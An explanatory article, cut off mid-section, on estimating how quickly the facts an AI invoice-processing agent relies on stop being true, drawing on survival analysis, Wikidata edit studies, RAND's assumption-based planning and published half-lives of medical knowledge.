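# Estimating how quickly the premises behind an AI deployment expire

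## What a deployment takes for granted, and when a premise has expired

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and calls other software, for instance to look up a record or send a payment. The people who set one up rely on facts about its surroundings, such as which interfaces exist, which version of the model is in use, what the law requires, and who approves what. Some of these facts will stop being true within weeks, and others may outlast the agent. The agent will often keep running even after a fact it relies on has stopped being true. Work on how long such facts last comes from three older fields: survival analysis (the branch of statistics used in medicine to study the time until death or relapse), research on databases of facts, and military planning.

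A hypothetical wholesale company uses an AI agent to read invoices, check them, enter them in the ledger and release the payments. The agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that AI agents use to find and call outside tools. This deployment depends on ten facts.

| | Kind | Premise | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Requests go to the model version that the company tested | The provider shuts that version down or redirects requests |
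| 2 | Tool | The document reader returns the invoice total in the field "total" | The vendor renames or removes the field |
| 3 | Tool | The ledger accepts entries in the present format | The vendor drops the format |
| 4 | Tool | The bank's payment interface accepts the present sign-in method | The bank withdraws the method |
| 5 | Tool | The company register answers look-ups by tax number | The register closes or changes the look-up |
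| 6 | Law | The standard sales tax rate is 20% | A new rate takes effect |
| 7 | Law | No rule requires a person to approve payments under €1,000 | Such a rule takes effect |
| 8 | Approver | Ruth Keller approves invoices above €10,000 | She leaves, changes post or loses the authority |
| 9 | Approver | Paul Mertens approves changes to suppliers' bank details | He leaves, changes post or loses the authority |
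| 10 | Supplier | Harbour Packaging is in business | It closes, or another firm absorbs it |

Each of these is a premise, a fact about a deployment's surroundings that must hold for the deployment to work as intended. A premise expires when it stops being true, whether or not anyone notices. Suppose Keller gives up her post on 30 June, the personnel office changes the staff directory on 12 July, and on 3 August someone asks why eleven invoices are still waiting for her. The premise expired on 30 June. The later dates reflect the company's record-keeping and don't measure how long the premise lasted. Database researchers call the first date the valid time, when something happened in the world, and the second the transaction time, when someone entered it. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge* (Shrinivasan and Razniewski, 2022) attaches both to each statement, though the valid time is often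 missing.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) treats a fact as a function of time. The answer to "who approves large invoices?" stays the same for a period, then changes to another name. Each name is correct from its start date up to, but not including, its end date. In these terms, a premise is one such period, and it expires on the end date.

*Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes US joint military doctrine, which separates facts, such as the verified locations of forces, from assumptions, which are suppositions. In a deployment, a fact can become an assumption as time passes. "Keller approves large invoices" is a fact in the doctrine's sense on the day someone confirms it with her, but it is an assumption a year later if no one has confirmed it again.

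### The vocabulary of lifetimes

The shelf life of a premise is the time from its last confirmation until it expires. Each new confirmation restarts the count, so shelf life differs from the age of the fact. Harbour Packaging may have traded for thirty years, but the premise that it still trades could have a shelf life of four months. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) insist in *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers, that a study state what the event is and when observation starts and stops. Two published lifetimes for the same kind of fact may differ only because one was measured from when the fact became true and the other from when it was last checked.

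For a group of similar premises, the survival curve S(t) gives the share still true at age t. The hazard rate h(t) is the rate at which the premises that are still true expire, per unit of time. The half-life is the age at which S(t) reaches one half; medical statisticians call it the median survival time. Either function determines the other:

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t), and S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

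If the hazard is constant, the curve is S(t) = exp(−ht) and the half-life is ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 / h. Nothing guarantees that it is constant. Here are two invented groups of 100 premises, all confirmed on the same day:

| Years since confirmation | Group A: still true | Expired during the year, of those left | Group B: still true | Expired during the year, of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
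| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 60 | 40% | 79 | 21% |
| 2 | 55 | 8% | 63 | 20% |
| 3 | 50 | 9% | 50 | 21% |

Both groups have a half-life of three years, but the half-life alone doesn't show how the risk changes as a premise ages. A premise that has lasted one year has an 83% chance (50 of 60) of lasting two more if it is in group A, and a 63% chance (50 of 79) if it is in group B. The hazard in group B is roughly constant at 0.23 a year, while in group A it is highest early on. Real data often look like group A. For example, Clark and colleagues describe 825 women with ovarian cancer. About a third died within a year of diagnosis, and the hazard fell afterwards.

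A lifetime is censored when it is only partly known. Most often the premise is still true when the record ends, so we know only that it lasted at least that long (right censoring). Suppose the record of group B stops after two years. Thirty-seven premises have expired, and their average lifetime is a little over eleven months. That average leaves out the 63 premises that were still true, so reporting it alone would suggest that premises last less than a year, when their half-life is three years. A premise may also turn out to be false at the first check, with no sign of when it failed (left censoring). *Censoring in Clinical Trials*, a review of survival methods, traces interval censoring to periodic monitoring. If the company checks its approvers every quarter, for example, it learns only that Keller's authority ended between two checks. Nearly every lifetime that a deployment's owner collects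 will be uncertain in this way.

### Writing a premise so that someone can see it end

"The bank connection works" is a poor premise. Nobody could say on which day it stopped being true, or which of several things had stopped. A usable record has five parts: the subject, the claim, the date of last confirmation, the source, and the event that would end it. For premise 4:

- Subject: the bank's payment interface.
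- Claim: it accepts the sign-in method that the agent uses.
- Last confirmed: 3 November 2026.
- Source: a test payment of one cent, and the bank's developer documentation of the same day.
- Ending event: the bank stops accepting the method.

Each record should carry one claim, and its subject and claim should be narrow enough to be true or false on a given day. If a record states both that Keller approves large invoices and that the threshold is €10,000, a change to either can end the record, and a later reader of the log will not know which one changed. The claim should also describe behaviour, not just give a name, because a tool can keep its name while its behaviour changes (a silent change).

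How long a premise stays true also depends on how broadly it is worded. "The ledger has an interface" will probably stay true for many years, while "The ledger accepts entries in the present format" may fail at the next release. The agent needs only the second, narrower premise. A lifetime estimated for the broad premise is of no use for the narrow one, but someone borrowing a published figure can easily confuse the two.

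The source of a premise needs more care than it usually gets, because it affects how a later contradiction should be interpreted. If the interface passed a test on 3 November and fails it in March, the premise expired in between. But if someone copied the claim from an old manual, it may already have been false in November.

### Changes in the record and changes in the world

In the log of the company's list of approvers, expiries look the same as corrections and late additions. For example, one edit replaces Keller with her successor because she has left. In another, a clerk changes the threshold from €1,000 to €10,000 because somebody had mistyped it. A third adds Mertens in May, although he has approved bank details since January. Only the first edit records an expiry. The list may also contain an entry that was never true, such as a deputy who never had any authority. The log won't show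 that error until someone discovers it, and the edit will then look like an expiry.

Logicians have already drawn part of this distinction. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), a chapter by Katsuno and Mendelzon in a volume edited by Gärdenfors, distinguishes updating a knowledge base because the world has changed from revising it because new information has arrived about a world that hasn't. They argued that the standard rules for rational revision need drastic changes before they can describe updates. The difference matters a lot in practice for the invoice agent. When Keller leaves, the approvals she gave in May remain valid, but when it emerges that the deputy never had authority, someone has to recheck every payment the deputy released.

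Shrinivasan and Razniewski studied how often edits to Wikidata, a public database of facts maintained by volunteers, reflect changes in the world. They began with the 27 changes made to the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's entry in 2018. Two reflected new events, including his move to Juventus. Ten filled in older facts that had been missing, such as who his father was, and fifteen were corrections, such as changing his height from 185 to 185.4 centimetres.

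They then collected all 4,429 changes to the same set of properties in 2020 for 2,533 Premier League footballers. They chose four of the properties, drew 50 changes at random for each, and coded the 200 by hand.

| Property | World changed | Completed late | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of sports team | 17% | 47% | 35% |
| Award won | 15% | 58% | 26% |
| Participated in | 2% | 67% | 31% |
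| Country for sport | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| Mean of the four | 9% | 62% | 29% |

The 9% is a rough estimate. It comes from about 18 edits out of 200, so the true value could plausibly be 6% or 14%, and it weights the four properties equally regardless of their share of all edits. Even so, counting every edit in an edit log as an expiry would overstate the expiry rate about elevenfold. Under a constant hazard, a half-life of three years would appear to be a little over three months.

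Dividing by eleven does not correct the log's count, because the number of edits per real change varies by property. It is about six for a player's team and fifty for the events he took part in. For the country he plays for, no edit reflected a real change, so the ratio has no finite value. The log also misses some changes in the world, and coding the edits cannot reveal them. Not every change in the world is an expiry, since a player who wins an award gains a new fact while the earlier ones remain true.

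Shrinivasan and Razniewski also tested simple rules for sorting the edits automatically. The best rule counts a change only if the new value has its own date and that date falls within the period. Of the changes it picked out, 83% were real, and it caught 87% of the real ones. It made no errors on teams in the sample. But the rule needs dates, which Wikidata's editors seldom supply. About 99% of the footballers had at least one dated team entry, while for the property with the next-best coverage the figure was 3.9%. The raw number of past edits was nearly useless even for identifying which properties change at all. Its F1 score, where 0 is the worst and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0 to 0.48 across five classes of people and organisations.

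The 9% comes from footballers' entries on a volunteer-run site, so it shouldn't be applied to a bank's release notes. A vendor's changelog may well contain mostly real changes. It makes sense to reuse the procedure, though, by sampling whatever log is available, classifying the sample by hand, and only then computing a rate. The result is also a reason to include the date of the event in the premise record, next to the date it was entered.

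If a language model helped write the list of premises, the list needs a separate check for entries that were never true. Elbadry and colleagues asked six models about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, and sorted the wrong answers by whether the name had ever been right. One model named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when Josh Shapiro held the office; Wolf was a former governor. Asked who coaches the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, the same model gave a name that appears nowhere in the club's record of coaches. Summed over the six models, their counts give 2,989 wrong answers of these two kinds about facts that had changed since training, and in 2,139 of them (72%) the person named had never held the position. The models were small, with training data that ended between 2022 and 2024, and current ones may do much better. But when a premise from a model's memory turns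 out to be false, this evidence suggests that it is more likely to have never been true than to have gone out of date.

### Premises of absence

Premise 7 is that no rule requires a person to approve payments under €1,000. Negative premises like this are common, and people seldom write them down. Other examples are that nobody else changes the ledger while the agent is working, and that no second supplier has a name the document reader could confuse with Harbour Packaging. Many positive premises also include a negative one. For example, "Keller approves large invoices" normally also means that nobody else has to approve them.

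A premise of absence expires when something new appears, which is awkward to watch for because there may be no warning. The bank can write to the users of a sign-in method before withdrawing it, but no legislature writes to the people who are relying on the absence of a law. The rate of expiry for a positive premise can be estimated from how long similar things last, while for an absence the estimate depends on how often new things of the relevant kind arrive. A broad absence ("no rule restricts automated payments") tends to end sooner than a narrow one because more things can end it.

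Confirming an absence is hard too. Databases such as Wikidata work under the open-world assumption, which treats a missing statement as unknown rather than false. Shrinivasan and Razniewski note that changes in the world can make negative statements incorrect, though they do not measure how fast. They also tested a rule that treats any list with at least one entry as complete, so any later addition counts as a change in the world. Only 23% of the changes it flagged were real, so someone who had concluded from those lists that there were no other entries to add would mostly have been wrong at the time.

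So the record of an absence should include where someone searched, how far the search reached, and where a new item would first appear. For premise 7, the record might read, "Searched the national payment regulations and the tax authority's guidance on 3 November 2026. Did not search industry-specific rules. A new rule would appear first in the official gazette." With that gap recorded, a company that later finds an industry rule from 2024 will know that the premise was never true and will not count it as an expiry.

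### Load-bearing premises and their signposts

A real deployment may have hundreds of premises, too many to watch with equal care. Assumption-based planning is a way to choose which ones to watch most closely. RAND, an American research institute, developed it for the US Army around 1990, when the end of the Cold War had overturned the Army's long-range plans. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. They deliberately include no test of how well supported the assertion is, because people readily mistake their firmest judgements for facts.

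An assumption is important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. Dewar calls such an assumption load-bearing in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), the book that grew out of the report. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event would make it fail within the planning horizon, the furthest date that the plan considers. The definition includes a horizon because every assumption would be vulnerable without one.

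The test for load gives unexpected results. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies and had spent a great deal preparing for that, but the assumption carried no load because its operational concept would stay the same if it had to fight alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective carried a lot, since the concept made little sense without it. In the invoice example, the premise about the company register (premise 5) carries little load, because a clerk can check tax numbers by hand for a while if the look-up fails. The premise that Mertens examines requests to change bank details carries a lot. If he leaves and nobody examines them, the company may pay a fraudster, and it would have to halt payments until someone else took over the check.

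The assumptions that matter are often unstated. Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions in the Army's plan, 15 explicit and 8 implicit, and among the examples they print, they judged only implicit ones to be arguably important. They find assumptions by going through the plan for statements that reflect a choice and asking what about the world makes that choice the right one. In an agent's configuration, each threshold, hard-coded name and omitted check reflects a choice. For example, the agent pays small invoices without asking anyone because someone believed premise 7, perhaps without ever putting it into words.

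To find out what might change, the RAND team had 16 experts imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years and could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the present before advising the Army. Fourteen of them finished the exercise. Their questions showed which changes they thought were both possible and relevant. A company could run a small version in an afternoon by having staff imagine they have been away for a year and list what they would ask before switching the agent back on.

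Each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable gets one or more signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show a change in its vulnerability. Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake, and admit that this is difficult. For example, one United Nations peacekeeping mission would not have shown that the UN was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. Late deliveries from Harbour Packaging are similarly weak evidence, while an insolvency filing is strong evidence. For the model version, the natural signpost is a deprecation, the provider's announcement that it will withdraw the model. For Keller, it is a letter of resignation, which the personnel office will see well before the agent's owner does, so that office should watch for it.

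A signpost helps only if it comes early enough. The RAND report gives a short procedure for deciding whether a protective action can wait. It can wait if a warning will leave enough time for the action to take effect, or if there will be no warning but the company can act quickly enough once the premise has failed. Otherwise, the action belongs in the present plan. Suppose the bank gives two months' notice before it withdraws a sign-in method, and the company needs three months to move to another. The company then has to start the work before any notice arrives. Appointing a deputy for Keller takes a day, so it can wait, provided that a day's delay in large invoices does no harm.

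There is little evidence that the method works. Its developers, Dewar and colleagues, acknowledged that nothing done in the short term could prove the value of a planning method, and relied instead on whether planners found it useful. Dewar offers cases from his own practice, such as a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the boom would last. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the firm had finished doing so.

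The method is also of limited use for estimating shelf lives. Planners are asked what could happen within the horizon and warned against predicting what will, so the method sorts premises into vulnerable and safe without estimating how soon any of them is likely to fail. It comes closest to such an estimate when the list grows too long and planners may rank the entries by risk, which the report describes roughly as importance multiplied by the probability of failure within the horizon. Planners judge that probability themselves. In survival terms it is 1 − S(t), where t is the time between the last confirmation and the horizon.

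## What published half-lives of knowledge measured

The owner of the invoice agent needs a survival curve to judge how likely a premise is to fail before the horizon, and the easiest way to get one would be to borrow it from published work. Published half-lives of knowledge range from 2.4 years for technical reports in physics to 200 years for conclusions in surgery. Differences in subject explain only part of that spread, because the figures also measure different things. Some measure how long readers keep citing a paper, and others measure how long experts accept a claim, how soon medical advice needs revision, or how soon a professional's training becomes outdated.

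### Citations that fade

Burton and Kebler (1960), in *The “half‐life” of some scientific and technical literatures*, applied the half-life of radioactive matter to scientific literature, hoping to help libraries plan their collections. They usually get the credit for this comparison, but Száva‐Kováts (2002), in *Unfounded attribution of the “half‐life” index‐number of literature obsolescence*, documented that others had used the term earlier and that Burton and Kebler granted the comparison only "some validity", arguing that literature and radioactive matter differ in an essential way.

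The following year, in *Technical Reports in Physics Literature*, Burton and Green counted 335 citations to technical reports in six months of two American physics journals. Half of the cited reports were less than 2.4 years old, compared with 4.6 years for physics literature as a whole. In a footnote, they wrote that the proper name for this measure was the median age. They had no reason to check whether any of the reports had turned out to be wrong, since librarians mainly need to know which ones people will ask for.

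A citation half-life can be short even when nothing is losing its use. Suppose that a field's output doubles every ten years and that researchers cite old and new papers equally often. Half of all papers are then less than ten years old and receive half of all citations, so the half-life is ten years. Larivière, Archambault and Gingras (2007), in *Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature*, link changes in the age of cited work to the end of science's exponential growth. Griffith, Servi and colleagues (1979), in *The Aging of Scientific Literature*, found that a single journal can age at very different speeds for different groups of users. Line (1970), in *The ‘Half‐Life’ of Periodical Literature*, warned that many of the published figures held only for the sample behind them.

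People have still used citation half-lives to argue that guidance needs updating. For example, *Analysis of the Status of Chinese clinical practice guidelines development* cites a half-life of three years for documents in biology and medicine, derived from Burton and Kebler's equation, to support updating clinical guidelines regularly. But doctors can stop citing a paper long before or long after its advice becomes wrong.

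Popular accounts often trace the "half-life of knowledge" to the economist Fritz Machlup, who is known for measuring the size of the knowledge industry in *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States* (1962). *Fritz Machlup, the “Knowledge Industry,” and Alvin Toffler* (1996) quotes his finding that knowledge production, in which he included stationery and typewriters, made up almost 29% of adjusted gross national product in 1958. This figure has no bearing on how long a fact lasts.

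Samuel Arbesman, a network scientist, popularized the idea in his book *The Half-Life of Facts* (2012). In passages reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Half-life of Facts*, he compares facts to uranium atoms. Nobody can predict when one atom will decay, but half of a lump of uranium will decay in 704 million years, and he argues that facts in bulk are just as predictable. Gardner, in *There Are No Eternal Facts*, a profile of him, gives half-lives of about 13 years for the information in a physics textbook and a little over nine for economics. She doesn't say how anyone measured them, so it's unclear whether the textbooks had become wrong or merely gone out of use. One of Arbesman's examples does rest on claims that experts examined individually.

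### Claims that experts no longer accept

Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, extracted the conclusion that best summed up each of 474 articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis published between 1945 and 1999. Six liver specialists read the conclusions in random order, without knowing the date, the journal or the authors. In 2000, they judged 60% still true, 19% obsolete but not false, and 21% false, and the half-life was 45 years. Nearly half of the conclusions no longer judged true had therefore become obsolete without being refuted, so a half-life that counted only refutations would be longer.

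Negative conclusions, such as that a treatment makes no difference, lasted much longer than positive ones. Among the randomized trials, 68% of the negative conclusions survived for 50 years, compared with 14% of the positive ones. This does not suggest that premises of absence, such as premise 7, will also last longer. A drug that had no effect in 1970 still has none, but a legislature can pass a new rule at any time.

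The study's weak point is how it dated failures. The specialists gave their verdicts in 2000, and the analysis treated every failed conclusion as having failed that year. If later work refuted a 1950 article in 1955, the article still counted as having lasted 50 years. The survival curve is consistent with this error. Clough's editorial for physicians, *Keeping up with medical ‘truth’*, gives the survival at 50 years as 26%. If half of the conclusions were still true at 45 years, almost half of those would have had to fail within the next five. More likely, many had failed decades earlier. Clough nonetheless presented 45 years as the half-life of medical truth in general, although the study covered only one specialty.

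Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010), in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, went back to the same articles in 2009. They accepted the criticism and estimated a year of failure for each failed conclusion. The half-life was again 45 years, with 85% of conclusions surviving for 20 years and 52% for 40. The far end of the curve is still doubtful because the paper's 50-year survival figures are hard to reconcile. One comparison gives 50% and 46% for the two halves of the sample, while another gives 35% for 93% of the same sample.

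The follow-up also allows a simple test of the 45-year half-life. If the 285 conclusions that were true in 2000 had been expiring at that constant rate, about 37 would have failed by 2009. The specialists found three. Knowledge about the liver may have a much longer half-life, but it seems at least as likely that people who are asked whether they want to change an earlier verdict mostly keep it.

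Surgeons had already estimated half-lives for knowledge in their field. According to The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong*, John Hall and Cameron Platell reviewed abstracts from a surgical journal from 1935 to 1994 and estimated a loss of truth of 0.75% a year and a half-life of 45 years. In *Half-life of surgical truth in general surgery*, James, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave 15 senior surgeons 293 statements from the *British Journal of Surgery*, which first appeared in 1913. They estimated a half-life of 200 years.

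Much of the gap between 45 and 200 years comes from how the half-life was calculated. James and colleagues found that the share of "true" answers fell by 0.25 percentage points for each year of an article's age, and 50 divided by 0.25 is 200. That calculation assumes that new statements start at 100%, but the surgeons rejected more than half of all the statements, and on the fitted line even articles from 2013 score only about 60%. The line crosses 50% for articles about 40 years older than that, which is close to the earlier result. Many of the rejected statements may never have been true, so a half-life doesn't apply to them.

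The surgeons also disagreed with one another. The most lenient accepted 64% of the statements and the strictest 36%. That difference of 28 percentage points is larger than the fitted line's 25-point drop over a century.

### Advice that needs revising

Clinical guidelines and systematic reviews (studies that pool the trials on a question) are closer to the premises of a deployment, because people act on them and someone has to decide when to revise them. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, Shekelle and colleagues (2001) reassessed 17 American guidelines by surveying the panels that wrote them and searching for new evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and one remained undecided. At 3.6 years, 90% of the guidelines were still valid, and by 5.8 years half were out of date. Shekelle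 and colleagues recommended reassessing guidelines every three years.

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures. Their standard for when a review needed updating was stricter than most. A review met it if, for instance, new trials changed the statistical significance of a main result, changed the size of an effect by at least half, or revealed a new harm. The median time until a review needed updating was 5.5 years, but 23% needed it within two years of publication and 7% before publication.

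Those figures depend on the starting date. Only 11% of the reviews had a signal within two years of the end of the reviewers' literature search. The end of the search corresponds to the last confirmation of a premise, and a typical review appeared in the medical indexes more than a year after its search ended.

A review can need updating and still be correct. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* reports that only 3% to 9% of updates by Cochrane, an international organisation that maintains a large library of reviews, lead to changed results and conclusions. Other figures reflect reviewers' habits more than the evidence. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* reports a median time to update of 35.4 months, which depends on when reviewers finished the work.

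When Shekelle and colleagues did their study, nobody had validated their method for judging whether advice was out of date, a limitation that *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* also records. *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews* (Shekelle, Motala and colleagues, 2014) later compared quick judgements on 127 conclusions with full updates of the same reviews. Of the 85 conclusions judged still valid, 83 agreed well with the full update, compared with only 22 of the 42 judged possibly, probably or certainly out of date. Experts were therefore much more reliable when they said that advice still held than when they said that it had expired.

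The newest of these studies most closely resembles a deployment's own log. NICE, the institute that issues clinical guidance in England, searched weekly for new evidence bearing on its COVID-19 guidelines. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,182 individual recommendations from March 2020 to August 2022 and found a median lifetime of 739 days. For whole NICE guidelines, the paper cites an earlier figure of 60 months. Advice on drugs lasted a median of 335 days, compared with 775 days for other treatments. Recommendations based on numerical evidence lasted 321 days, compared with 739 for those based on a committee's consensus, perhaps because a new trial can't overturn a recommendation that doesn't cite any trials.

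Even this careful record groups different kinds of change together. A recommendation's life ended when NICE published a change, on average 29 days after the trigger. About one change in six was minor, such as a new link or a clearer sentence, and merging a guideline into another counted as a major change. The median of 739 days therefore understates how long the advice itself remained valid.

### Skills judged out of date

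The Rheumatologist puts the half-life of an engineering degree at about ten years in the 1960s and about five now. Gardner warns medical students that almost everything they learn will need replacing or updating within five years. That warning is hard to reconcile with the liver study, in which 85% of conclusions survived for twenty years.

Surveys that ask professionals to estimate the half-life of their own field's knowledge produce the same sort of number. Respondents answer without a list of facts or the dates on which any of them failed. They may also be estimating how much value their training has lost. A degree can lose half its value while everything it taught remains true, because the job has come to require things that nobody taught at the time. Such estimates may help a training department plan its courses, but they don't measure how quickly knowledge becomes false.

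### Regularity in the aggregate

Arbesman answers critics who point to the unpredictability of single facts by saying that his claim is only about facts in bulk, where chance differences cancel out. Two independent teams lend him some support with similar estimates of median life, 5.8 years for medical guidelines and 5.5 years for reviews. But a half-life can be stable without the hazard being constant, as it is in radioactive decay. Survival figures from four of the studies can be compared with that constant-hazard pattern.

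| | Half-life | Loss if the hazard were constant | Loss reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver conclusions (Poynard and colleagues, 2009 data) | 45 years | 27% in 20 years | 15% |
| American guidelines (Shekelle and colleagues) | 5.8 years | 35% in 3.6 years | 10% |
| Systematic reviews (Shojania and colleagues) | 5.5 years | 22% in 2 years | 23% |
| COVID-19 recommendations (McFarlane and colleagues) | 739 days | 52% in 781 days | 75% |

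Only the systematic reviews went out of date at a roughly constant rate, with about the same fraction of the remaining reviews expiring each year. Few guidelines expired in the first three years, but after that they expired quickly, though a sample of 17 is too small to establish the shape of the curve. Guidelines and reviews have nearly the same half-life, but a two-year-old review is more than twice as likely to be out of date as a two-year-old guideline.

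The COVID-19 recommendations differ from radioactive decay in another way. A quarter of them ended in the six weeks between day 739 and day 781. Atoms decay independently, but an institute can withdraw a guideline and all its recommendations on one day. A software vendor can also withdraw a whole set of interfaces at once.

A single deployment also has too few premises for chance variation to average out. If ten independent premises each have an even chance of expiring within three years, the number that expire could easily be anywhere from two to eight. With a thousand such premises, the share would almost always fall between 47% and 53%. A regulator or large vendor that watches thousands of deployments might see Arbesman's regularity, but the wholesale company wouldn't.

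Carl Bergstrom, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, objected that Arbesman treats two different things as facts: scientific claims, which change as research advances, and statistics such as crime rates, which change because the world does. Nearly all of a deployment's premises are of the second kind, so they need updating rather than revising. The published half-lives also aren't on one scale, because the liver study counted one conclusion per article, Shekelle and colleagues counted whole guidelines, and McFarlane and colleagues counted single recommendations.

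Scientific claims also have no gold standard of truth, as *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* acknowledges, so a panel's vote has to stand in for one. This is less of a problem for a deployment, since checking whether the bank still accepts a sign-in method doesn't require a panel.

Arbesman acknowledges that the rates change. In an interview that Farnam Street quotes, he says medical knowledge turned over much faster when medicine was changing from an art into a science. A half-life computed from articles published from 1945 to 1999 averages over such changes in rate, so it may not fit any of the years in which someone wants to use it.

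### What a deployment can borrow

The estimated chance that a premise expires within a year depends heavily on which half-life is used. Assuming a constant hazard, the chance is 1.5% with the 45 years from the liver study, 12% with the 5.5 years for systematic reviews, and 53% with the 335 days for COVID-19 drug advice. An owner free to choose among these half-lives could justify almost any re-check interval.

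None of the invoice agent's ten premises is a scientific conclusion or clinical advice, so these numbers don't apply to it directly. They would matter for an agent that answers doctors' questions from published guidance. For that agent, a reasonable first guess at the half-life is five to six years for an ordinary guideline and about a year for drug advice in a field where new trials appear every week. The medical figures may also serve as a loose comparison for official guidance in other fields, such as a tax authority's manual, until someone has counted how often that manual changes.

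The published figures describe the wrong process for premises about interfaces, model versions, approvers and suppliers. A medical conclusion is usually overturned slowly, because researchers have to run new trials, publish them and persuade their colleagues, and competent people disagree for a long time along the way. Premise 3 stops being true on the day the ledger's vendor drops a format, and premise 8 on the day Keller gives up her authority. Each change takes one decision by one party, and no evidence has to accumulate first. A lifetime estimated from medical data would probably be too long for most such premises, though the data can't show by how much.

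How the researchers sorted their data is more useful to the owner of the invoice agent than their numbers. McFarlane and colleagues separated drug advice from other advice, and a single half-life for all 1,182 recommendations would have hidden a twofold difference between the two. The owner can likewise keep a separate count for each kind of premise.

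## Estimating a lifetime from a record of changes

The wholesale company can draw its own survival curves if it has a record of how long similar facts lasted in the past. The work takes five steps:

1. Choose a reference class, the group of similar facts whose record will serve for the forecast. For premise 8, that Ruth Keller approves large invoices, the class could be everyone who has held an approval authority at the company.
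2. Find the date on which each fact in the class became true and the date on which it stopped being true.
3. Mark the facts that are still true as censored, and note how long each has lasted so far.
4. Estimate a survival curve or a rate, using the censored lifetimes as well as the complete ones.
5. State how uncertain the estimate is.

The choice of class is a compromise between similarity to Keller and the number of recorded cases. Approvers in her own department resemble her closely, but only two or three of them may ever have lost their authority. The whole workforce would supply hundreds of departures, but most employees have never approved anything and may leave at a different rate.

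The current staff directory is a poor source for the dates because it omits everyone who has left. Old directories help, but if they go back only to 2020, someone who gained approval authority in 2015 and still held it in 2020 should enter the calculation in 2020, with five years already served. A colleague who gained it in 2015 and lost it in 2017 is missing from the record, so counting the first person's earlier five years would make approval authority seem to last longer than it does. Statisticians call this problem left truncation.

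### A survival curve for eight approvers

Suppose the company finds eight people. Four lost their authority after 4, 9, 16 and 27 months, and four still hold it after 11, 20, 34 and 40 months. The usual tool for such a record is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It produces a curve that estimates the share of people who still hold their authority after a given time. The curve starts at 1, and at each expiry the estimator multiplies it by the share of people still under observation who kept their authority.

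| Month of expiry | People under observation just before | Share who kept their authority | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.60 |
| 27 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.40 |

The person with 11 months so far is one of the seven counted at month 9 and then leaves the calculation without lowering the curve. The curve first drops below one half at month 27, so the half-life is 27 months. The curve stops after month 40 because nobody is left to observe.

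If the company dropped the four censored people, only the lifetimes of 4, 9, 16 and 27 months would remain. Half of those had ended by month 9, so the half-life would appear to be a third of the Kaplan–Meier figure. Counting the four as if they had lost their authority today gives 16 months, which is closer but still too low.

The curve also gives a forecast for someone who has already served for a while. An approver who has held the authority for 16 months has a 67% chance (0.40/0.60) of still holding it after month 27. In general, if a premise had age a when someone last confirmed it, its chance of lasting a further time t is S(a + t)/S(a).

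With only eight people, the curve is very uncertain. At month 27 the standard error is about 0.20, so the 95% range for the share still in authority runs from almost zero to 80%. The method also assumes that censoring is unrelated to the risk of expiry. Suppose the personnel office takes people off the list when they resign, a month before their authority ends, and the company counts them as censored. The record then omits the end of their authority, so the curve stays too high.

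### A single rate, and records without any expiry

If the hazard is constant, it can be described by a single rate, estimated as the number of expiries divided by the total time observed, including the time of the censored cases. The eight approvers served a total of 161 months and four lost their authority, so the rate is 4/161, or 0.025 a month and 0.30 a year. The half-life is 0.69 divided by the monthly rate, or 28 months, which is close to the Kaplan–Meier figure.

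The standard error of the rate is roughly the rate divided by the square root of the number of expiries in the record, so four expiries give an error of about 50%, and 25 give about 20%. For the approvers, the 95% range is 0.08 to 0.76 a year, or a half-life between eleven months and eight and a half years. A company that wanted a more precise estimate would have to pool its record with those of similar firms.

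Some records contain no expiries. If the company has watched ten suppliers for two years and none has closed, the formula gives a rate of zero, which is not credible. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. With a constant rate λ and a total observed time T, the chance of seeing no expiry is exp(−λT). That chance falls to 5% when λT is ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so the 95% upper limit for the rate is 3/T. For twenty supplier-years without a closure, the limit is 0.15 a year, which corresponds to a half-life of at least 4.6 years.

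An older formula gives a best guess rather than a ceiling. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) recounts how Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the chance that the sun would fail to rise tomorrow. He imagined drawing balls from an urn and assumed that every possible share of black balls was equally likely before the first draw. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next one is black is then 1/(n + 2). For the suppliers, n is 20, so the chance is 1/22, or about 4.5%, for any one of them over the coming year. Both this estimate and the ceiling treat the twenty supplier-years as independent, but two good years for the economy could have protected all ten suppliers at once.

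### Facts seen only at checks

Periodic checks can miss some changes entirely, as well as the exact dates of the changes they detect. If the company compares the document reader's output fields with last month's list, it can't tell two changes within the month from one.

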